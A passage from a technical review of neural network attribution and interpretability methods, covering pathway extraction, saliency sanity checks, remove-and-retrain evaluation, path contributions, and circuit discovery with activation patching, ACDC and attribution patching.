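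Both propositions are correct, but they add little, because the full network is also locally linear unless some neuron's sum is exactly zero, which rarely happens by chance. Khakzar and colleagues say that pathways found by pruning are not guaranteed to be linear, because they may contain dead neurons. But dead neurons don't prevent linearity, since a sum of −1 is as far from zero as a sum of 1. Even {h3, k2}, the misleading pathway that pruning finds in the small network, gives a linear ball with a radius of one third. A better reason to reject this pathway is that its map is (0, 0, 0).

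Freezing widened the ball in the example, but the wider ball applies only to the frozen network. At (1.4, 1, 1), which is 0.6 from the original input, the frozen network outputs 2.4, while the full network outputs 2.6 because k2 has become active.

Freezing can also shrink the ball. Suppose a single input x = 1 feeds two neurons, u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(0.9x), which feed a third, w = ReLU(u − v). All three switch when x falls to 0, so the radius is 1. With v frozen at 0.9, w switches when x falls to 0.9, and the radius drops to 0.1.

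Ignoring more of the network is also an easy way to get a wide ball. The pathway {h1, k1} has a radius of 2, and freezing every neuron gives an unlimited radius and an empty map. Khakzar and colleagues don't measure the radius in a real network, so they rely on experiments to argue that the map shows the right pixels.

### Decoding a pathway into an image

To see what a pathway responds to, Khakzar and colleagues generated images from it by gradient ascent on the pixels, with the network's weights fixed. For example, they obtained images of figs from 2% of VGG-16's neurons. Without constraints, this method tends to produce meaningless patterns that strongly activate the network, so they used techniques that favour natural-looking images, such as requiring the response to survive small transformations of the image.

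An image of figs is weak evidence for the pathway by itself, because maximising the unrestricted network's score for "fig" also produces fig-like features. The contrast with the noise from most pruned pathways is more informative, but this is a single example that the researchers judged by eye.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that judging saliency maps by eye is risky, because an edge detector, which uses no neural network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some of them. They proposed replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the map with the original after each step. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. They also trained networks on shuffled labels to over 95% training accuracy and compared the resulting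 maps with those from normally trained networks.

The tests used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Randomizing layers changed the maps from the ordinary gradient and from GradCAM, which sums the channels of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their average gradient. Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back, gave the same map however many layers were random.

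Adebayo and colleagues tested relevance maps only indirectly, through gradient times input, which is equivalent to the epsilon rule in ReLU networks without biases. The outline of a bird stayed visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When they included the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. This difference arises because the gradient is multiplied by the input, so much of the visible shape comes from the picture itself. A pixel with the value zero scores zero whatever the weights are, and a pixel with a large value tends to get a large score, positive or negative.

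The gradient of a network with a single random filter can also show edges. Its value at a pixel depends only on which nearby neurons are active. The gradient is constant in a uniform area, where the same neurons are active throughout, and changes where the picture has an edge.

Khakzar and colleagues ran the weight test on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images. After randomising each layer, they compared the new map with the original using rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. They report that their maps "confidently pass". They also list the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 among the methods whose maps stay the same after randomisation.

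The ordinary gradient also passes, so passing is a modest achievement for the pathway gradient. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, give reasons to doubt that a bigger change means a better map. Several of them helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had an interest in the answer, but they support their objections with proofs and measurements.

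One study compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test on three networks and 1,000 ImageNet images. The occlusion test replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backprop and several versions of relevance propagation scored poorly under randomisation, but clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients under occlusion.

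Part of the explanation is that noise does well under randomisation. For two maps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is their covariance within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated random numbers have a covariance near zero and so a similarity near zero, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so they benefit from this.

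A good map also shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are randomised. If the intact lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't respond to it either, so the lake should stay irrelevant. Strongly active neurons tend to remain influential even under random weights. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for how often a group of weakly active neurons would contribute more to a neuron above than a group of strongly active ones. For groups of equal size whose activations differ by a factor of ten, it gives about 3%. In ResNet-34, part of the signal bypasses each block through a skip connection, so randomising one layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones.

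These points explain why maps change only partly while some trained layers remain. They are a weaker defence of a map that stays the same when every layer is random, because no learned features are left. Binder and colleagues accept that randomising the weights should affect the explanation, but they recommend using the test only as pass or fail, not to rank the methods that pass.

Whether a method passes can depend on how the test is set up. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built tasks from images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that both Guided Backprop and the ordinary gradient passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that don't modify the gradient are sensitive to randomising the weights, but that results depend on how this is done. Binder and colleagues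 also cite work in which integrated gradients fails on absolute scores but passes on signed ones.

The test was still in use in 2025, when *Disentangling Visual Transformers* applied it to a new image classifier and took the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. Given Binder and colleagues' results, that conclusion is too strong, because random noise would also have given low similarity.

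### Removing the least relevant pixels

The occlusion test is one of several that descend from the pixel flipping of Bach and colleagues. Khakzar and colleagues removed the least relevant pixels first to test whether the remaining pixels are enough for the prediction. They used ResNet-50 for ImageNet and Birdsnap (a collection of bird photographs), and a small eight-layer network for CIFAR-10. They used the pathway only to produce the map, and measured how removing pixels changed the full network's output. The table gives the area under the curve of the relative change in output, where lower is better.

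| Map | CIFAR-10 | Birdsnap | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.037 | 0.090 | 0.046 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.028 | 0.085 | 0.044 |
| Gradient times input | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.043 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.041 |
| GradCAM | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronMCT | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronIntGrad | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
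| The same, smoothed | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.009 |

Khakzar and colleagues stress the improvement over gradient times input and integrated gradients, because those methods score pixels with the same two measures of contribution used to select neurons. But the pathway gradient also doesn't multiply by the input in its last step, as both of those methods do. The ordinary gradient is the closest comparison, since the pathway gradient is the same quantity computed with some neurons frozen. Freezing them cut the area to about a quarter on CIFAR-10, a ninth on Birdsnap and between a fifth and a quarter on ImageNet. This is strong evidence that selecting neurons improves the map, but not that correlated pixels are the reason.

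The pathway gradient performs almost the same as GradCAM. Its advantage is finer detail, because GradCAM's map has only the resolution of the last convolutional layer.

The test's weakness is that the network never saw images with missing pixels during training. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) argues that a drop in performance may therefore have causes other than the loss of the features. This probably hurts speckled maps most. With a smooth map, the test first removes whole areas of background and leaves the object intact, while with a speckled one it makes small holes everywhere, including in the object.

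### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how serious this weakness is in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on normal pictures fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on the altered pictures reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the images looking unfamiliar, not from lost information.

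Their remedy, remove-and-retrain or ROAR, has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image, using the original network.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop means a better map.

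Retraining the model after removing features was tested on artificial data with 16 features, 4 of them informative. Features were removed in the order of a ranking that put the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good. When the model was retrained, accuracy didn't fall until all the uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone.

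The gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than a random ranking on ImageNet, Birdsnap and Food 101, and often did worse. Averaging the gradients of 15 noisy copies of an image didn't help either. Squaring the gradients before averaging them, or taking their variance, did much better than the random ranking. Hooker and colleagues couldn't explain why, but noticed that these two versions removed whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

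Khakzar and colleagues did not use ImageNet because retraining on it would have taken too much computation. They report 105 training runs on CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap, but their appendix lists eight methods, five removal levels and three repetitions, which would make 120. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, and lower values are again better.

| Map | CIFAR-10 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
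| Gradient | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.702 | 0.243 |
| Gradient times input | 0.723 | 0.242 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| GradCAM | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronMCT | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronIntGrad | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.524 | 0.090 |

The pathway gradient again does far better than the pixel-level methods and about as well as GradCAM. It ranks first on both datasets only after smoothing by morphological opening, which removes small isolated bright spots. The table doesn't include a random ranking, so it doesn't show whether the weaker methods beat chance.

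Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining has a drawback, because the map is tested on a different network from the one it explains. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs by their ears alone. A correct map highlights the ears, but a new network trained on images with the ears removed can learn to use the nose. Its accuracy may hardly fall, in which case the correct map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues test several removal levels because they expect such redundancy to show up as a sharp drop in accuracy once enough pixels are gone.

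### The shape of the removed area

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem. The positions of the removed pixels can reveal the answer. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right of an image, a good map marks the object, and removing it leaves a blank patch on that side. A retrained network can use the patch to answer correctly, so its accuracy stays high and the map scores poorly.

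They express this in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side largely determines the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third offsets the second, but is zero if the mask can be determined from the altered image, as when every removed pixel has the same special colour.

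Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD (remove and debias), therefore makes the mask hard to recognise by filling the gaps with noisy interpolated values. This makes retraining unnecessary and reduces computation by up to 99%. They also report that the rankings from removing the most relevant pixels first agree more closely with those from removing the least relevant first. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that the interpolation relies on properties of images, so ROAD doesn't carry over to other kinds of data.

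A different objection concerns smoothing and bears directly on the pathway gradient's lead. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; revised for a 2026 workshop) starts from the data processing inequality. This theorem implies that an operation that uses only the finished map, such as a blur, can't add information about the network. If blurring improves a map's score anyway, the improvement must come from something else.

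Their counterexample has two features, and the label always equals feature 1. Some explanations mark feature 1 as important and others mark feature 2. Replacing them all with a fixed map that always marks feature 1 improves the ROAR score, because ROAR then always removes the feature that equals the label. The score improves even though the fixed map contains no information about the network or the explanation method.

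In practice, a blur has a similar effect. Song and colleagues applied a Gaussian blur to nine kinds of map and tested them on three image datasets at three removal levels. The blur improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. A filter that spreads each local maximum over its neighbours improved the score in 74 and 76 comparisons, respectively.

The likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can fill in scattered holes from the surrounding pixels but can't restore a large missing area. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, a retrained network reached 70.99% accuracy when half of the pixels were removed at random places, but only 28.15% when one randomly placed rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither removal used any information about a network. The same effect may also explain the success of the squared and variance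 maps that removed whole objects.

Morphological opening, like a blur, uses only the finished map, so the drop from 0.574 to 0.524 on CIFAR-10 can't mean that the smoothed pathway gradient contains more information about the network. Khakzar and colleagues remark that GradCAM's smooth maps seem to help it in this test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) similarly reports that another method caught up with GradCAM on CIFAR-10 after smoothing.

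ROAR's bias also favors GradCAM's coarse maps, so the unsmoothed maps' tie with them is a good result for maps with pixel-level detail. It is unclear how much of the gain over the ordinary gradient comes from choosing better pixels and how much from less scattered maps. On CIFAR-10, freezing improved the area by 0.154 and smoothing by another 0.050. Testing an equally smoothed ordinary gradient would help separate the two effects, but Khakzar and colleagues report smoothed results only for their own maps.

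Song and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of each map's smoothness next to its ROAR score. Without any artificial blurring, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and removal level. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* proposes Meta-Rank, a benchmark that compares methods across many settings. Averaging over settings can reduce the influence of an unusual setting, but it wouldn't remove a bias toward smooth maps that most settings share. Song and colleagues tested only images, and they note that the bias may take a different form in text.

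## Contributions of single paths

A neuron's score under NeuronMCT or NeuronIntGrad combines the effects of all the paths through it. If one strong path through the neuron raises the output and another lowers it by the same amount, the neuron scores zero, like a neuron that has no effect on the output. Scoring each path separately can distinguish these two cases.

### The product of derivatives along a path

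To find a path's contribution, multiply the local derivatives along it, and average that product while the input moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

C_p = (x_s − x′_s) · ∫₀¹ (∂a₁/∂a₀) · (∂a₂/∂a₁) · … · (∂y/∂a_{L−1}) dα

Here x_s is the input where the path starts, a₀ is that input's current value, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations of the path's neurons. Each derivative is evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′) and covers only the direct connection between two neighbouring neurons. As in the ordinary gradient of a ReLU network, the product of these derivatives equals the product of the path's weights when all its neurons are active, and is zero otherwise.

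The chain rule makes the gradient a sum of such products, so the contributions of all paths from one input add up to that input's integrated gradients score. The contributions of all paths through a hidden neuron add up to the neuron's conductance. Conductance is related to the NeuronIntGrad score, but it is computed by moving the network's input along the line instead of scaling one layer's activations. The contributions of all paths in the network add up to f(x) − f(x′).

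For x = (2, 1, 1), the four paths of the small network have these contributions with three different baselines:

| Path | Baseline (0, 0, 0) | Baseline (0, 1, 1) | Baseline (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 → k1 → y | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| x2 → h2 → k1 → y | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 → h1 → k2 → y | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| x3 → h3 → k2 → y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 3 | −1 | 0 |

The last column compares two inputs that both give an output of 3. Neuron h1 scores zero there, but its paths score 1 and −1. As x1 increases from 1 to 2, k1 rises by 1, while k2 falls by 1 and then stays inactive. The path scores show this change of route, which does not appear in the output or in h1's own score.

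The middle column shows how h1 suppresses k2, which neither relevance nor gradients at the input revealed. The unit k2 is active from x1 = 0 until x1 reaches 1.5, so the path through it contributes −2 · 1.5 = −3. With the usual all-zero baseline, k2 is never active along the line, so the suppression is again invisible. A path's contribution therefore depends on the baseline, and a poor choice can hide the effect a researcher is looking for.

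### Influence paths and patterns in language models

Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, used this quantity to study how a two-layer LSTM predicts "run" rather than "runs" after "boys", even with another noun such as "tree" in between. An LSTM reads a sentence word by word and uses gates to control what it keeps in memory. The researchers explained the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. Their baseline replaced the subject's word vector with the midpoint between its singular and plural vectors, so the paths carried only grammatical number.

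In every type of sentence, the largest positive contribution came from the same route, which enters the second layer's memory at the subject and stays there until the verb. It made up 33% to 47% of the total positive contribution in the simplest sentences, which have 16 paths, and 3% to 7% in the longest, which have 41,561. The equivalent route from an intervening noun pushed towards the wrong verb if the noun's number differed from the subject's.

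Lu and colleagues tested the subject's route by setting the gates outside it to their average values. In sentences with one intervening noun, accuracy was 70%, compared with 87% for the full model and 50% for guessing. When they averaged only the gates on the subject's route, accuracy fell to 51%. The route is clearly necessary, but by itself it recovers only about half of the model's advantage over guessing. Averaging only the gates on the intervening noun's route raised accuracy from 87% to 93%.

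Listing every path is impractical in a transformer. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) counts at least 10^11 paths for an average sentence in BERT, a transformer that predicts blanked-out words, even when each attention head is treated as a single unit. The paper therefore scores patterns, where a pattern is the set of all paths that pass through a few chosen nodes. The search starts with only the input word and the output, then adds one node per layer, choosing the node that keeps the pattern's contribution highest.

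The ablation test kept the nodes on the patterns of all words that favoured the correct answer and zeroed the rest. With word positions as nodes, accuracy on four subject-verb tasks was 96% to 100%, about the same as the full model's, while keeping random patterns of equal size gave 55% to 60%. When the nodes were individual attention heads and skip connections, accuracy fell to between 56% and 70%.

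The ablated model chose correctly between "himself" and "herself" 99% of the time, compared with 73% for the full model. A gap this large means that the subnetwork doesn't reproduce the full model's behavior. The selection of words to keep relied on the correct answer, so some of the high accuracy probably comes from leaving out the evidence that misled BERT.

### Relevant walks in graph networks

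Relevance propagation can also score single routes through a network. A graph neural network takes a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes, and in every layer updates each node from its neighbours. A walk through the network picks one node per layer. Each node holds many neurons, so one walk contains many neuron-level paths. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) scores a walk by passing relevance backwards and, at each layer, keeping only the part that belongs to the walk's node. Concept Relevance Propagation filters channels in the same way.

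In one test, Schnake and colleagues started from an empty graph and added nodes in the order that an explanation predicted would raise the output fastest. A higher average output means a better explanation. For VGG-16, they treated positions in the image as nodes on a 14 × 14 grid. Walks scored 14.04, relevance assigned to single nodes 13.18, and random order 7.90. They call their method systematically the best in the benchmark, but on a sentiment task GNNExplainer, which searches for a mask over the graph's edges, scored slightly higher at adding nodes (20.23 against 20.05).

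### Completeness at every level

Liu and colleagues build on influence paths in a framework they call Complete Path Contribution. They acknowledge that their score for a single path is mathematically equivalent to the influence-path score, but they extend it to any subnetwork by summing the contributions of the paths that lie wholly inside it. If smaller subnetworks divide a larger one's paths among them without overlap, their contributions add up to the larger one's.

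This theorem follows almost directly from the definition. The contributions of the paths through a neuron add up to the neuron's contribution, those of a channel's neurons add up to the channel's, and those of a layer's channels add up to the change in output. Positive and negative totals are therefore on the same scale at every level. Computing a subnetwork's contribution takes only one backward pass per integration step, with a mask that blocks everything outside the subnetwork. The no-overlap condition is needed because neurons in different layers can share paths, and adding up their scores would count those paths twice.

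As with filtered relevance, a subnetwork's contribution isn't the output it would give by itself, because the derivatives come from the full network.

### Cancellation in d = a + b − ab

A function with two inputs, a and b, shows how paths relate to interventions. One hidden neuron computes c = ab, and the output is d = a + b − c. If each input is 0 or 2, the function is an exclusive-or, since d is 2 when exactly one input is 2, and 0 otherwise.

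Each input has a direct path to d and another through c. With a baseline of zero, the direct path from a contributes a. On the path through c, the local derivatives are αb and −1, so its contribution is

a · ∫₀¹ (αb) · (−1) dα = −ab/2

At a = b = 2, the two paths from a contribute 2 and −2, so a's total contribution is zero, although setting a to zero would raise the output from 0 to 2.

Liu and colleagues compare their scores with path patching, which here replaces what a single path carries with its baseline value. "Patch one" is the output lost when only that path is patched. "Keep one" is the output gained by restoring that path when all the others are patched. For the Shapley value, the paths are the players. For a = b = 2, their formulas give:

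| Path | Contribution | Patch one | Keep one | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a → c → d | −2 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| b → c → d | −2 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| b → d | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 0 | −4 | 4 | 0 |

Patching either path into c removes the whole product, so patching the paths one at a time counts the product twice. Keeping only one path never restores the product, so keeping them one at a time leaves it out. The path contributions avoid both errors, and here they equal the Shapley values.

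That equality holds whenever the output is linear in each path's copy of its input while the other copies stay fixed, which isn't true of most ReLU networks. In the small network with x = (2, 1, 1) and a baseline of zero, the two paths through k2 have Shapley values of −1.5 and 1.5, but both have a path contribution of zero. Liu and colleagues accept that the measures can disagree, and recommend path contribution as a complete summary that takes little computation.

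### Searching for the k strongest paths

At a single value of α, finding the strongest path is easy. A path's score is a product, so the best way to continue from a neuron doesn't depend on how the path reached it. A program can work backwards from the output, storing the best continuation from each neuron.

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, used this for relevance, where a neuron-level walk's score is also a product. To find the second-best walk, they group the remaining walks by the layer where they first depart from the best one, find the best walk in each group, and take the highest-scoring of these. Repeating this finds the exact top K walks by absolute relevance in polynomial time. They could only approximate the top node-level walks, because each one's score is a sum over many neuron-level walks, so the best way to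 continue a walk depends on its earlier part.

Integration creates the same obstacle, since it adds up products from different points on the line. The continuation that is best at one point may be dead at another. Lu and colleagues concluded in their work on BERT that this rules out polynomial-time methods such as working backwards, and so settled for a search that could miss the strongest pattern. Liu and colleagues give up the guarantee on running time instead, and use a best-first search:

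1. For every neuron and integration step, compute the largest absolute product that any continuation to the output could have.
2. For each partial path, multiply the absolute value of its own product at each step by that maximum, and add up the results. No complete path that begins this way can have a larger absolute contribution than this bound.
3. Take the partial path with the highest bound, extend it by one layer in every possible way, and put the extensions back in the queue with their own bounds. If an extension reaches the output, use its exact absolute contribution.
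4. Whenever a complete path reaches the front of the queue, return it as the next strongest, and stop after k paths.

Each returned path is at least as strong as every path not yet returned, because its exact score is at least as high as all the remaining bounds. The search can therefore stop early, and the paths found so far will still be the strongest. However, the bound assumes the best continuation at each step separately, and there may be no single path that achieves this. If the bounds are far too high, the search wastes time on partial paths that turn out to be weak, and it is not guaranteed to finish quickly.

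In the 12-layer network with about 10^28 paths, the search found the strongest 100,000 in 11 minutes. The time grew roughly linearly with k at the upper end of the range tested, but faster than linearly with depth. Memory use peaked at 80 GB on a laptop with 36 GB, so the laptop had to move data to disk. For GPT-2 small, a single table of derivatives between two layers would take 2.5 TB, so Liu and colleagues don't claim that the search works neuron by neuron on language models.

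They name only one earlier exact search, which finds a single best path, and overlook the top-K search by Xiong and colleagues. Their advance is handling the integral, which relevance doesn't involve.

In a network with three hidden layers and about 1.6 billion paths, fewer than 0.1% of the paths were enough to account for half of the output. Accounting for the same share took about 1% of the edges between two layers, or nearly 10% of the neurons in a layer. Liu and colleagues conclude that computation is sparser at the level of paths. This is true in percentage terms, but 0.1% of the paths is still 1.6 million paths, while 10% of a layer is about 13 neurons, few enough for a person to read through.

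### A silent neuron in a digit classifier

The clearest example of cancellation comes from a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained on MNIST. Liu and colleagues looked for a neuron that was often active and important overall, but whose activation was a poor predictor of its contribution, and chose neuron 13 in the first hidden layer. It is strongly active on pictures of a 3 but contributes almost nothing to the score for "3".

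16,384 paths lead from this neuron through the second and third layers to that score. Their positive and negative totals are both large and almost equal in size. The totals are similar in size to those for other digits' scores on which the neuron has a strong net effect, so it has little net effect on this score because its paths cancel, not because they are weak. Replacing the black baseline with grey, white or the average picture had little effect on either total.

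One selected neuron doesn't show that cancellation is common, so Liu and colleagues repeated the measurement for the whole first layer and every combination of digit and output score. They divided the gross contribution (the positive and negative parts added without their signs) by the size of the net contribution. For h1 in the small network with the baseline (0, 1, 1), this ratio is 5, since its paths contribute 2 and −3. In the MNIST network, the ratio was roughly three times as large when they split each neuron's effect into paths as when they split it only into connections to the next layer. Three networks trained from different random starts gave nearly the same result.

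Splitting a sum into smaller parts can never reduce the gross total, so some increase is inevitable. The important finding is that the increase is threefold. Repeating the measurement on untrained networks would help show how much of it comes from learning.

The path scores also agreed well with interventions. For the 100 strongest paths from neuron 13, Liu and colleagues patched each path while setting different random groups of other first-layer neurons to their baseline values, in 3,001 combinations. The contributions stayed close to the patching effects, with differences much smaller than many of the variations between combinations. Patching all the positive paths at once, or all the negative ones, also changed the output by about the predicted amount. So, at least for this neuron, the two cancelling totals are not just a result of how the chain rule splits up a gradient.

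### Attention heads and a model of the retina

Liu and colleagues also applied the method to ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, but with much larger units. They picked two layers and grouped the paths by which attention head they used in each, or whether they bypassed the heads through the residual stream. For 50 pictures of pill bottles, the groups that used a head in only one of the two layers contributed most. Groups that used heads in both layers contributed little, but they included positive and negative parts, which varied in strength from picture to picture and sometimes changed sign. Three other classes showed similar cancellation. This is evidence of cancellation in a larger network, but it doesn't yet explain the network's predictions, because the researchers don't claim to know what these head pairs compute.

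Paths are easier to interpret in a three-layer convolutional model of the mouse retina. The model was fitted to recordings of how 36 retinal ganglion cells, which send signals from the eye to the brain, responded to natural films. Each of the two hidden layers has 16 channels, which stand for cell types, so only 256 channel-level paths lead to each ganglion cell.

For one cell, the strongest inhibitory paths became active when the excitatory ones peaked, and ran through the same second-layer channels. This suggests that inhibition sharpens the response rather than constantly suppressing it. At one such peak, three of the 256 paths were enough to reproduce the cell's receptive field, the pattern of light that drives it, with a correlation of 0.95. Across all 36 cells, the gross contribution was 2.7 to 12.8 times the net contribution, with a median of 6.2.

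The paths also separated two known cell types, ON cells, which fire when light increases, and OFF cells, which fire when it decreases. Liu and colleagues extracted each cell's dominant combination of paths, and these combinations were more alike within a type than between types (average similarity 0.35 against 0.18). The path analysis did not use the cell types, so this is a good sign that the paths reflect real differences between the cells. The paths describe the fitted network exactly, but they are only hypotheses about the retina. The network's predictions had a median correlation of only 0.42 with the recorded responses, or 0.60 after correcting for noise in the recordings.

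## Circuit discovery in language models with attribution and patching

Research on circuits usually starts from a task instead of a single input. A standard example is indirect object identification, where a model is given "After Anna and Ben went to the shop, Anna gave a book to" and should continue with "Ben". Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out by hand how GPT-2 small does this. Their circuit includes name mover heads, which copy a name to the output, and S-inhibition heads, which keep the name movers from copying the subject, Anna. Later researchers have checked the results of automatic methods against this circuit.

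### Activation patching

To test a component, circuit researchers usually replace its activation with its value on a contrasting prompt, where Khakzar and colleagues would use zero. Here the second prompt could be the same sentence with "Ben gave a book to" at the end, so that the right answer becomes "Anna". The researcher runs the second prompt and stores its activations, then runs the first prompt again with one component overwritten by its stored value. The usual measure is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Ben" minus its raw score for "Anna". Write L for this measure, x for the original prompt, x′ for the contrasting one and n(x′) for the component's activation on it. The component's effect is

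c(n) = average over prompt pairs of [ L(x, with n set to n(x′)) − L(x) ]

This technique is called activation patching, and Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as other names for it. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2024) report that the literature contains many variants of the technique, with little consensus on method.

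In the small network, patching h1 from x′ = (0, 1, 1) into the run on x = (2, 1, 1) sets h1 to zero, so the output rises from 3 to 4 and the effect of h1 is +1. The effects of h2 and h3 are zero because each has the same activation on both inputs.

### Path patching and ACDC

The effect of +1 combines two opposing routes from h1 to the output, which can't be seen from the total alone. Path patching separates them by changing the value a component sends along one connection while keeping the original value on its others. Patching only h1 → k1 changes the output by −2, and patching only h1 → k2 changes it by +3. These are the path contributions for the baseline (0, 1, 1) with their signs reversed, because patching moves from x to x′ instead of from x′ to x. The two effects add up to +1 because the output is the sum of k1 and k2, but in a real model path effects need not add up to the total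 effect.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2023) developed the technique into a formal way of stating which parts of a model a behaviour depends on. Researchers often work backwards from the output. They first find the heads that affect it directly, which in the example are the name movers, and then the heads that affect those. This only locates the important heads, as *The Same But Different* (2024) points out. To learn what a head computes, a researcher needs further evidence, such as which words it attends to.

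Conmy and colleagues automated the backward search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm, ACDC, works as follows:

1. Represent the model as a graph, with attention heads and MLP blocks (the blocks of ordinary neurons) as nodes and the connections between them as edges.
2. Start at the output and move back towards the input.
3. At each edge, replace the value it carries with the value from the contrasting prompt, and measure how much the output changes.
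4. If the change is below a chosen threshold, leave the edge replaced for good. Otherwise, restore it.

The edges that remain form the circuit. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), researchers most often measure the change by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC recovered most of the circuits people had previously found by hand. They also used it to find the outline of a new circuit for predicting gendered pronouns in GPT-2 small. The search is greedy, so its result can depend on the order of the edges and the threshold.

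### How a circuit differs from a pathway

We can run ACDC by hand on the small network, considering only the edges above the first hidden layer and using a threshold of 0.5 on the change in y. The table compares replacing values with those from x′ = (0, 1, 1) to replacing them with zero.

| Edge | Change in y, values from x′ | Decision | Change in y, zeros | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 → y | −2 | keep | −3 | keep |
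| k2 → y | +3 | keep | 0 | remove |
| h1 → k1 | −2 | keep | −2 | keep |
| h2 → k1 | 0 | remove | −1 | keep |
| h1 → k2 | +3 | keep | 0 | remove |
| h3 → k2 | 0 | remove | 0 | remove |

With zeros as the baseline, the circuit contains h1, h2 and k1, the same pathway that NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad select. With the contrasting input as the baseline, it contains h1, k1 and k2. This second circuit includes the dead neuron k2 because its inactivity is part of what distinguishes x from x′. It leaves out h2, which supplied a third of the output, because h2 behaved the same on both inputs. The two circuits differ only because of the baseline, since the rest of the search was the same.

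Neither answer is wrong, because a baseline of zeros is suited to explaining what produced the output, while a contrasting input is suited to explaining why the model produced that output instead of another.

Pathways and circuits also differ in three respects that the example is too small to show:

- A circuit, unlike a pathway, usually comes from averages over many prompts, which can hide the fact that individual prompts take different routes.
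- Pathway researchers select neurons or channels, while circuit researchers mostly select heads, blocks or edges. Individual neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers now replace them with learned features.
- Pathway analysis usually ends with a map of the input. Circuit analysis aims at an account of what each part computes, such as "this head copies a name", and may never say which words mattered.

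### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component, and ACDC needs one for every edge. This is affordable for a few hundred heads, but quickly becomes impractical for individual neurons or large models. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaces the separate runs with a linear approximation:

ĉ(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n

Two forward passes give the activations on the two prompts, and one backward pass on the original run gives the gradients for all components. If n(x′) is zero, the size of this estimate is the NeuronMCT score. Attribution patching therefore uses the same approximation as NeuronMCT, but applies it to a contrast between two prompts rather than to removal.

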